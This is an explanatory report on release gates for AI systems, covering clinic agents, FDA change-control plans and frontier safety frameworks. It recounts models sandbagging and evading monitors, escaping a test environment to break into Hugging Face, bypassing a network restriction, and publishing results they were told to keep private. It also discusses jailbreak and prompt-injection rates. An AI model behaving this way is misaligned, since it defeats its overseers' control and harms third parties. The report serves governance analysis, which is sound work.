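A clinic could restrict an AI agent the way California closed freeways to automated cars but left streets open to them. If the clinic's refill agent mishandled blood thinners, the clinic could stop it from refilling those drugs on its own, let it practise on such calls with a nurse approving each step, and let it keep handling other refills. This works when ordinary software can check whether an action is within the limits, as it can with a drug code, a web address or permission to send a prescription.

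Unlike roads, a conversation can't be mapped in advance. A caller who asks for a routine refill and then mentions chest pain has left the intended use mid-call, and the clinic depends on the model to detect this, much as Waymo depends on its software to detect cones. The refill agent has a safer fallback because it can pass the call to a nurse, while a car that stops on a freeway creates a new danger.

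Developers of language models also have less data on human performance to compare their systems with. National statistics cover crashes and miles driven, but Utah's officials found little data on how carefully doctors review prescription renewals. Failures are also harder to detect. A crash usually leaves damage and a record, while a patient who takes wrong advice may never tell the developer, so a low number of complaints is much weaker evidence of safety than a low number of crashes.

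Language models are easier to test at scale than automated cars, since a developer can run thousands of written conversations without putting anyone on a road. But it is hard to imitate the people involved. Roadworks crews aren't trying to fool Waymo's cars, while someone attacking a browser agent will keep changing the wording until the attack works. An agent's success against last year's attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle next year's.

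## Testing again when the system changes

A test result can also go out of date when the developer changes the system. Waymo's cars started driving past stopped school buses after an update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and tests of earlier releases could not have revealed the problem. A pass applies to one version of a system, used with particular tools and data, by particular people, for a particular purpose.

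### What can void a pass

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the parts of a language-model product that can change: the model, the prompts (the developer's written instructions), the way the product retrieves documents, the guardrails, the logic that coordinates its steps, and the interface. On the refill line, a new model might stop asking about side effects. Someone who shortens the prompt to speed up calls might cut the sentence about chest pain. A new pharmacy database might list drug strengths in a different unit, and a new booking tool would let the agent book a patient for next week when she should go to hospital today.

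A pass can also stop being valid when the software hasn't changed. If the clinic starts taking calls from parents about their children's medicines, or staff start using the agent to change doses, the old test doesn't cover the new use.

These parts also affect each other. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like an experienced clinician, triage accuracy rose for GPT-5.3 Instant and fell for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt tuned for the old model may therefore make the new one worse, so the developer has to test the prompt and the new model together.

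### Intended use in device law

The United States has regulated changes to medical devices for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permits a manufacturer to sell a device for a stated intended use. Manufacturers often get this permission by showing, in a 510(k) submission, that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. They must generally apply again if a change to the device affects its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

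Software that improves through retraining could need a new application for every worthwhile update. The FDA therefore began accepting predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

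The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three components:

- a description of each planned change,
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with acceptance criteria,
- an assessment of its benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

FDA Law Blog's *Small Change FDA's Final Predetermined Change Control Plan (PCCP) Guidance* (2025) notes that the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of changes in the plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

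The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance includes a hypothetical program that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version passes if false alarms fall significantly and its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. Comparing each version with the original keeps small losses from adding up over several updates.

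In one variant of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer has to apply again before it can claim this capability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. In another example, a program that helps primary-care clinicians assess skin lesions needs a new application before patients can use it themselves. A manufacturer may also have to apply again if it tests a planned change with a method that differs from the one in its plan. In one example, the manufacturer of a ventilator program has to do so because it checks the new version against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

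### UpDoc's insulin app

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a real plan for UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the next instruction from the clinician's settings.

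UpDoc's plan covers changes to default values and the interface, references to new insulin products, extra dosing features, and new ways of getting data into the app. (The summary gives the total as six categories but lists only these five.) After every change, the software must pass all its automated tests, including regression tests, which check that existing features still work. It must calculate doses by fixed rules, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Readings from another app or glucose monitor must match manually entered values exactly, and all unit conversions must be correct. Specialists also review the changes, and UpDoc tests usability where the risk calls for it.

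These strict criteria suit arithmetic, but it is less clear how they apply to some of the changes in the plan. For example, UpDoc is allowed to add dosing based on meals but not to alter "core clinical decision-making", and the public summary doesn't explain how to distinguish the two. The plan also classes instructions in Spanish or Mandarin as an interface improvement, like colours and icons, although a mistranslated insulin instruction could put someone in hospital.

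UpDoc is also the best candidate for the first authorised device built on a language model. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the company announced the clearance in June 2026 and called the product the first medical software of its kind to use patient-facing large language models. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, concludes from the summary and a patent that the conversation surrounds a fixed dosing protocol (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*).

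The FDA cleared a dose calculator that patients can talk to and that uses the clinician's rules to determine the dose. The agency marked clinical studies and non-clinical performance data as not applicable, and relied on software documentation and studies of whether people could use the app safely. The clearance summary doesn't report how often the app records a spoken reading incorrectly. If the app records 240 when the patient says 140, the fixed rules will calculate the dose for 240.

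The plan also doesn't mention replacing the language model. To do that, UpDoc has to decide whether the replacement could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and apply again if so.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that in 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designations to two other products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft X-ray reports for radiologists to review. The designation gets the developer more help and a faster review from the FDA, but it doesn't permit sales.

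### Health chatbots outside device review

Many health chatbots never need a change plan because the FDA doesn't review them as devices. On 6 January 2026 the agency updated its guidance on decision-support software and on general wellness products. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* says the updates were meant to relax restrictions on low-risk products. The agency didn't ask for public comment before issuing either document, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026).

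The first exclusion covers software for clinicians. By law, such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals,
- it displays or analyses medical information,
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment,
- the professional can review the basis for its recommendations and needn't rely mainly on them.

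A chatbot that answers a doctor's question and shows the guideline it used could therefore avoid review. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains that under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation instead of several options. For example, a program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a report with a specific diagnosis, but it may not analyse the image itself, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

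The second exclusion covers general wellness, such as a chatbot that coaches people on sleep or exercise without claiming to treat a disease.

A chatbot that tells patients what to do about chest pain doesn't fit either exclusion easily. The first applies only to professionals, and chest pain isn't really a wellness topic. Whether the chatbot is a device then depends on its intended use, and a developer can say it isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT Health. The FDA has acknowledged that some or all of the generative AI functions now in healthcare may fall outside its oversight, but Covington points out that the agency hasn't specified which. The case for excluding the refill agent is weaker, since it deals with patients and acts on their prescriptions.

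The same gap limited the FDA's discussion of mental health. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to consider generative AI products intended to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Committee Meets on Generative AI Digital Mental Health Devices* (2025) reports concerns about how easily AI output could sway patients, the effects of long-term use, privacy, and how far clinicians should be involved. But the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Those tools include the ordinary chatbots that someone might tell about their depression. The FDA does not regulate most AI mental health tools, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health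 use*.

The committee could only advise. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices of all kinds and took comments until 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, although Mondaq reports that the official in charge, Rick Abramson, wants it to lead to formal guidance. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), from the aggregator Yesil Science, claims that the government is already letting medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to follow. This secondhand report needs confirmation from the FDA.

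### When someone else changes the model

A company that builds a health product on another company's model may not control when the model changes. In the discussion paper, the FDA treats the finished device as the thing to evaluate, so the device maker remains responsible for it even if the model's developer made the change. The agency asks how device makers could detect such changes. It is considering a range of responses, from a note in the manufacturer's records to FDA authorisation before the change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

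Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises device makers to negotiate fixed model versions and notice of changes with their suppliers. With a fixed version, the product keeps using the model that passed until the maker has tested the next one. The FDA has suggested that model developers could file confidential information with it, including commitments to announce updates. Filing would be voluntary, and the agency acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose much.

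Keeping a model at a fixed version doesn't keep it safe forever. Attackers keep finding new ways to mislead it, it won't know about a drug warning issued after its training, and the supplier will eventually stop running it. Everything around the model can also change, including the search index and the pharmacy's records.

Innolitics proposed rerunning a test every night to catch a supplier that changes a model without notice. Suppose the refill agent gets 2% of test calls wrong and the clinic runs 200 independent calls each night, so it expects four errors. An alarm set to go off at nine or more errors would give a false alarm about once in 50 nights. If a change raises the error rate to 5%, the alarm has a 67% chance of going off the first night and an 89% chance within two nights. But a test this size would probably miss a rise to 2.5%, or a new fault in a type of call that isn't in the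 test.

### Better on average and worse at one task

Newer models aren't better at everything. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored slightly below its predecessor in OpenAI's tests on HealthBench Professional, although the way OpenAI handled refusals may explain some of the difference. Still, a clinic would be unwise to assume that the newer model gives better medical answers.

Amazon's analytics agent is a clearer example of an average hiding a weakness. After its first stage of training, it beat the baseline overall but was less consistent. Amazon found the inconsistency during development, while Waymo found its school-bus fault only after most of its cars had the update.

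A regression test can reveal such losses if the developer compares the old and new versions call by call. Suppose the old refill agent handles 940 of 1,000 test calls correctly and the new one handles 955. The new version gets 40 calls right that the old one got wrong, and 25 wrong that the old one got right. If seven of those 25 calls involve blood thinners and none of the 40 do, the higher total is misleading. If the two versions were equally good with blood thinners, there would be only a 1 in 128 chance that all seven changes would go against the new one. Because the clinic noticed this pattern after looking at the results, it should check it on new calls about blood thinners before releasing the update.

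Some of the 25 may be noise, because a language model can handle the same call well once and badly the next time. The developer can measure this by running the old version twice. If the second run fails on 20 calls that the first handled correctly, 25 is not unusual.

UpDoc's rule that every test must pass would not work for a conversation, because even a very good agent will probably fail an occasional call in a long test. The developer could require a perfect score on the rule-based parts, such as the check that a drug is on the permitted list, and apply a statistical margin to the conversation.

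The grader has to stay the same too. If the developer changes the model that grades the answers, it should use the new grader to regrade the old system's answers. Otherwise an apparent improvement may come from more lenient grading.

### Trying an update on a few calls

Test calls can't include everything patients do, so the developer can try an update on live calls before releasing it to everyone. In a shadow trial, the new version processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. The FDA lists this as one possible way to test a device. Shadow trials work well for a single decision, such as whether to renew a prescription based on a completed form, but badly for a conversation, because the patient is answering the old version's questions and the new version might have asked different ones.

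For calls, the clinic has to let some patients talk to the new version. If a group of clinics with 20,000 calls a month sends 5% of them to the update, it handles about 1,000 calls in a month. If nurses normally correct the agent in 2% of calls and the update raises that to 4%, the trial would almost certainly show the increase. But, as in the first step of a staged release, a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 2,000 calls would probably not appear, so the trial can't replace test calls about rare emergencies.

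The clinics should pick the patients at random, since they would learn little about nights from a trial on quiet weekday mornings. They also need to keep the old version running so that they can go back to it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance on change plans whether they have criteria for returning devices to a previous version.

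### Which changes reopen the gate

Rerunning every test after every change would be wasteful. A developer can decide in advance how much testing each kind of change needs, and for the refill line the rules might look like this:

| Change | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in a text message | Automated regression tests |
| New pharmacy database or tool | Tests of every action that uses it, including lost connections and prompt injection |
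| New model or prompt | All test calls, compared with the version that originally passed, then a trial on a small share of live calls |
| New language or group of patients | New test calls from those patients, with their own pass mark |
| New use, such as changing doses | A new gate, starting with a new written scope |

When deciding which row a change belongs in, a team with a deadline will be tempted to classify a new prompt as a spelling correction. The clinic can guard against this by treating any change to text that the model reads as a prompt change. Small changes can also add up, so the clinic should repeat the full test after a set number of them or at fixed intervals, whichever comes first.

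Restrictions can take effect before testing. If the agent mishandles a drug, the clinic should remove that drug from the list the same day and test afterwards, because the worst likely result is extra work for the nurses. Putting the drug back should require the full test.

### The cost of waiting

A regulator could take longer to review a change than a developer takes to make the next one. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for UpDoc shows that the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and decided 85 days later. That figure covers only one product and excludes the time spent preparing the application. A developer that replaced its model every three months and needed clearance each time would barely get one version cleared before the next was ready.

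The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Innolitics argues that a study before release measures one version, frozen months before launch, and that monitoring afterwards catches failures nobody could have predicted. It wants the FDA to accept less evidence before release in return for more monitoring, which the FDA is considering. Innolitics earns money by building such tests and preparing applications, but its argument about frozen versions is sound.

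The choice between a long review and a short test depends on how quickly someone would notice a bad update. Suppose the refill line takes 20,000 calls a month and makes harmful errors in 1% of them. An update has a 90% chance of lowering the rate to 0.8% and a 10% chance of raising it to 3%. The table gives the expected number of additional errors if the long review catches every bad update and the short test catches three in four. The count includes errors that a bad update causes and errors that a good update would have prevented during the wait.

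| Policy | Bad update noticed after one month | Bad update noticed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 40 | 240 |
| Test for one week, then release | 19 | 69 |
| Review for three months, then release | 108 | 108 |

The long review does more harm than releasing the update untested if monitoring is good, but less than half as much if monitoring is poor. The one-week test does the least harm in both cases, although that could change if the bad update caused deaths instead of ordinary errors, or if the short test missed more than assumed here.

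A regulator that accepts monitoring in place of earlier evidence should therefore ask how long the developer takes to notice a fault. The developer could measure this by mixing recordings of known bad calls into those its reviewers check, and noting how many they catch and how long they take. The number of complaints doesn't measure this delay.

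## Safety frameworks: gates against dangerous capabilities

Under a safety framework, a high score on a test of a dangerous ability counts against release. If the model reaches a set level of that ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, before training it further.

### One result, two gates

Suppose a software company tests an agent for finding security flaws in the company's own code, and the agent finds 19 of 20. The company would count that as a pass and start using the agent. The developer of the underlying model should treat the same result as a reason for caution, because a criminal could use the agent to find flaws in someone else's code.

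OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Defenders want this skill too, because it helps them decide which flaws to repair first. OpenAI used the result as part of its evidence that Astra had reached the highest danger level in its framework.

Testing errors also have opposite effects at the two kinds of gate. If a model's training data included the answers, its score will be too high, which could let a bad system through a feature gate but would only cause a false alarm in a danger test. OpenAI suspected this problem with ExploitBench, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. A test that understates a model's ability keeps a good system behind a feature gate but lets a dangerous one out. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI therefore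 treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. It has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

A model might even do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. That would keep a feature gate closed, but it could open a gate that depends on a low score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This makes a low score from a similar model harder to trust. It doesn't show that Astra held back in its real evaluations, and its high scores on the cyber evaluations make sandbagging unlikely in those.

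### What the three frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold.

In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale, such as the skilled labour needed to find useful flaws. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. In self-improvement, a model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024.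 It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

The consequences of a High rating depend on the area. OpenAI has to protect a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity from theft, and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A High rating in self-improvement requires only protection from theft. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

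Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow a similar pattern, but they cover somewhat different dangers and impose different duties.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and exploratory levels for models that resist control |
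| Before release | Safeguards from High upwards | Safeguards, with published reports on the remaining risk | Safeguards and a review of the safety case |
| Internal use | Extra safeguards for some High models and all Critical ones | Risk reports also cover some internal models | Review of large-scale internal use at some levels of automated research |
| Training | Halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No unconditional promise to pause | Security against theft of the model, but no general promise to pause |
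| Effect of competitors | OpenAI may relax a requirement if a rival releases a similar system without comparable safeguards | A delay depends on Anthropic's lead | Google says its measures are worth less if others don't adopt similar ones |

OpenAI says that before relaxing a requirement under this exception, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. The argument for the exception is that withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can already use an equivalent one. But rivals could each cite the other's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing their own, and a second dangerous model could still give criminals help they could not get from the first.

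OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It sets a much lower bar for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and adds manipulation and loss of control to the dangers covered. Its highest cyber tier uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making an overall judgement, rather than by applying a fixed cutoff like the 98% agreement that Utah requires of Legion. It sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, then weighs them with expert opinion and other evidence, but it doesn't publish the scores in either framework. Relying on judgement is hard to avoid when nobody can safely measure the harm itself, but it leaves room for argument over words such as "many" and "reliably".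 For example, a model belongs in the middle tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by the software that monitors its written reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, but OpenAI hasn't given the number needed to judge whether that is close to "reliably".

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

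From 2023, Anthropic had the clearest rule about stopping, a commitment to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It removed this commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

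Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused, the world could become less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of development. It also said that test results often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strongest safeguards would be hard for one company to achieve alone. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

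Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told *TIME* that he found the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Requiring Anthropic to delay only when it has a lead is also a problem. If the three leading companies all adopted this condition and stayed close together, none would ever have to pause, even if all three thought their models dangerous. The condition also releases Anthropic from delaying when a rival is close, which is when a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners. However, a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort, and it is better for Anthropic to state this limit beforehand than during an emergency.

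thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a broader objection to Anthropic's strategy. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues that Anthropic can show that responsible practices are possible and use competition to spread them. thezvi replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that its own standards are still far too low. thezvi accepts that recruitment gives other companies a reason to copy Anthropic's good practices, so the disagreement is mostly about whether those practices are good enough to justify the race.

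Later in 2026, OpenAI paused important training runs twice, once for about two weeks and once for 11 days, and remained one of the leading developers. This is some evidence that a leading company can stop without losing its position, though a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model acted through tools, including during training and testing.

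Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company was tightening its controls further because of the preliminary evidence about Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the company Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from scored results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

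On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a rating it had never given a model before. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get access first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers.

These users got the standard version of Astra, which refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as building a working demonstration of an attack, according to eWeek. OpenAI limited those functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The high ExploitBench results came from Astra with those functions available, so they don't show what an ordinary subscriber could do with it.

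OpenAI had to show that its safeguards covered both criminals misusing Astra and Astra attacking something without permission. In a test of the first risk, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would still have a 36% chance of getting at least one past the refusals. Filters and account monitoring have to stop the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in November Anthropic researchers criticised refusal rates and single-prompt tests, because a user can also change the context gradually over a conversation.

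On the second risk, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many tests it ran, so readers can't estimate how often Astra might still try it. In a larger simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could come from worse detection, although OpenAI's other tests also point to better behaviour.

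OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. A hospital's security team might have to wait for access to a tool that would find flaws in its systems, while attackers could use another model. Withholding the strongest functions can therefore reduce safety as well as sales.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

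The framework's halt rule required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused a good deal of work and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It then described its safeguards for both risks and concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A generous reading is that OpenAI wrote the missing standard during August and then met it.

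Outsiders can't properly check whether the safeguards were sufficient, because the April 2025 version contains no Critical standard to compare them with. OpenAI had to decide what was enough when it already had a nearly finished and very valuable model. That doesn't mean it chose badly, but a developer that sets the pass mark after seeing the model may be influenced by what it has seen, as may a clinic that decides which calls to exclude after listening to them.

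On 18 August OpenAI promised to update the framework so that it covered training and release together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) went further and said the company was rewriting the whole rulebook. No new version seems to have appeared by late November 2026. OpenAI has instead published new practices one post at a time, and on 28 September it said it was still working on a framework for some of them. Many of these practices are stricter than the 2025 framework, but OpenAI can change a practice more easily than a published rule, and it is harder for anyone to show that the company has broken a practice.

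### Gemini 4 Argon and the model OpenAI held back

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two steps similar to Astra's. At the end of September, it gave the model to members of its Fairwind Program. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes these members as governments and trusted partners that need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that Google had named the next groups to get access but had not confirmed a date for a general launch.

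The limited stage lasted about two weeks. Google used it to test the safeguards further, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. A version with looser cyber limits remains available only to vetted specialists in the Fairwind Program.

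Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes the safeguards for the wider release. Google checks the request and the earlier conversation, looks inside the model for signs of misuse, and monitors the model's reasoning so it can interrupt a conversation that turns dangerous. In Google's tests, prompt injection succeeded against Argon 0.7% of the time, but this rate can't be compared with Anthropic's rate for its browser agent.

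OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. The model gave up less readily than earlier models when a task became difficult, but such persistence can also lead an agent to work around a restriction when it should stop and ask.

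This was closer to an ordinary feature gate, because OpenAI held the model back for not respecting limits well enough. The more capable a model is, the higher its pass mark for good behaviour should be. A coding assistant that occasionally exceeds its permissions is a nuisance if it can do little damage, but a serious danger if it can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI hasn't said what pass mark it used or how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

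OpenAI never released that version. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model is rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and is OpenAI's first public model rated High in self-improvement. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

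| Model | First users | Wider access | What remained closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, 3 September | Paying customers and developers, planned for the following days | Advanced cyber work, except for testers and approved defenders |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind members, end of September | Paying subscribers, developers and businesses, 13 October | The version with looser cyber limits, and all free access |
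| GPT-6.1 Astra | None outside OpenAI | None | The whole model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying customers and developers, 17 November | Same | Dangerous requests, through stricter filters |

### Why the gates moved earlier

A release gate protects the public only if the model can't reach the public before release, and several incidents in 2026 showed that models could do so.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their cyber skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards. This makes sense in a test of dangerous capabilities, because testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses every task, but it also made the test more dangerous than the finished product. OpenAI later tried to reconstruct what would have happened with the safeguards its public models had at the time, and concluded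 that they would have prevented the break-in.

Another failure occurred in ordinary internal work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company had given to a limited number of employees. The model misbehaved in ways that tests before deployment had missed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that it ignored an instruction to keep some test results private and published them online. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This staged internal release let OpenAI find the problem before selling the model, but it did not keep the test results private.

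Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such an incident was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Transformer also points out that a dishonest employee could misuse an unrestricted internal model, or a thief could steal it. And since developers now use models to write much of the code for their successors, a faulty or deceptive model could damage the next one even if it is never released.

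Even after OpenAI had tightened its controls, a model in training got past a network restriction on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The UK AI Security Institute likewise says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to develop better practices with companies rather than impose rules.

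These incidents show that a developer needs evidence before it gives a model internet access or a company account, just as it does before releasing the model to customers. This doesn't mean isolating every new model, since OpenAI could not have learned how the long-task model behaved in normal work without letting somebody use it.

### Reviews between research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, internal use and external release. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and reviewers look at both the model and its safeguards.

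During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on a model's good behaviour. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and uses teams of its strongest models to look for a way out. This test is sensible because a person might miss routes that another capable model would try, but a failed search doesn't show that no way out exists.

Employees use the model internally for practical work, which can involve the wider internet, company messages and source code. Isolating the model too strictly would make it useless for this work, so OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour, limits on its permissions and monitoring. Before employees began using Astra, OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that could block internal use. When it releases a model externally, OpenAI also has to deal with users it doesn't know, some of whom want the model to do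 harm.

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on an alarm in time. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its systems flagging a concern. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome. If the August limits still apply, almost all of a possible one-hour delay comes from deciding whether to stop. An agent can do a great deal in an hour, so for the most dangerous actions it would be safer to pause automatically and have a person decide whether to resume.

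OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and said that securing its research systems had delayed frontier work. A company under pressure will want to reduce the expense and delay of these controls, so a review should also check that the protections in the written plan are still running.

### What a safety case adds

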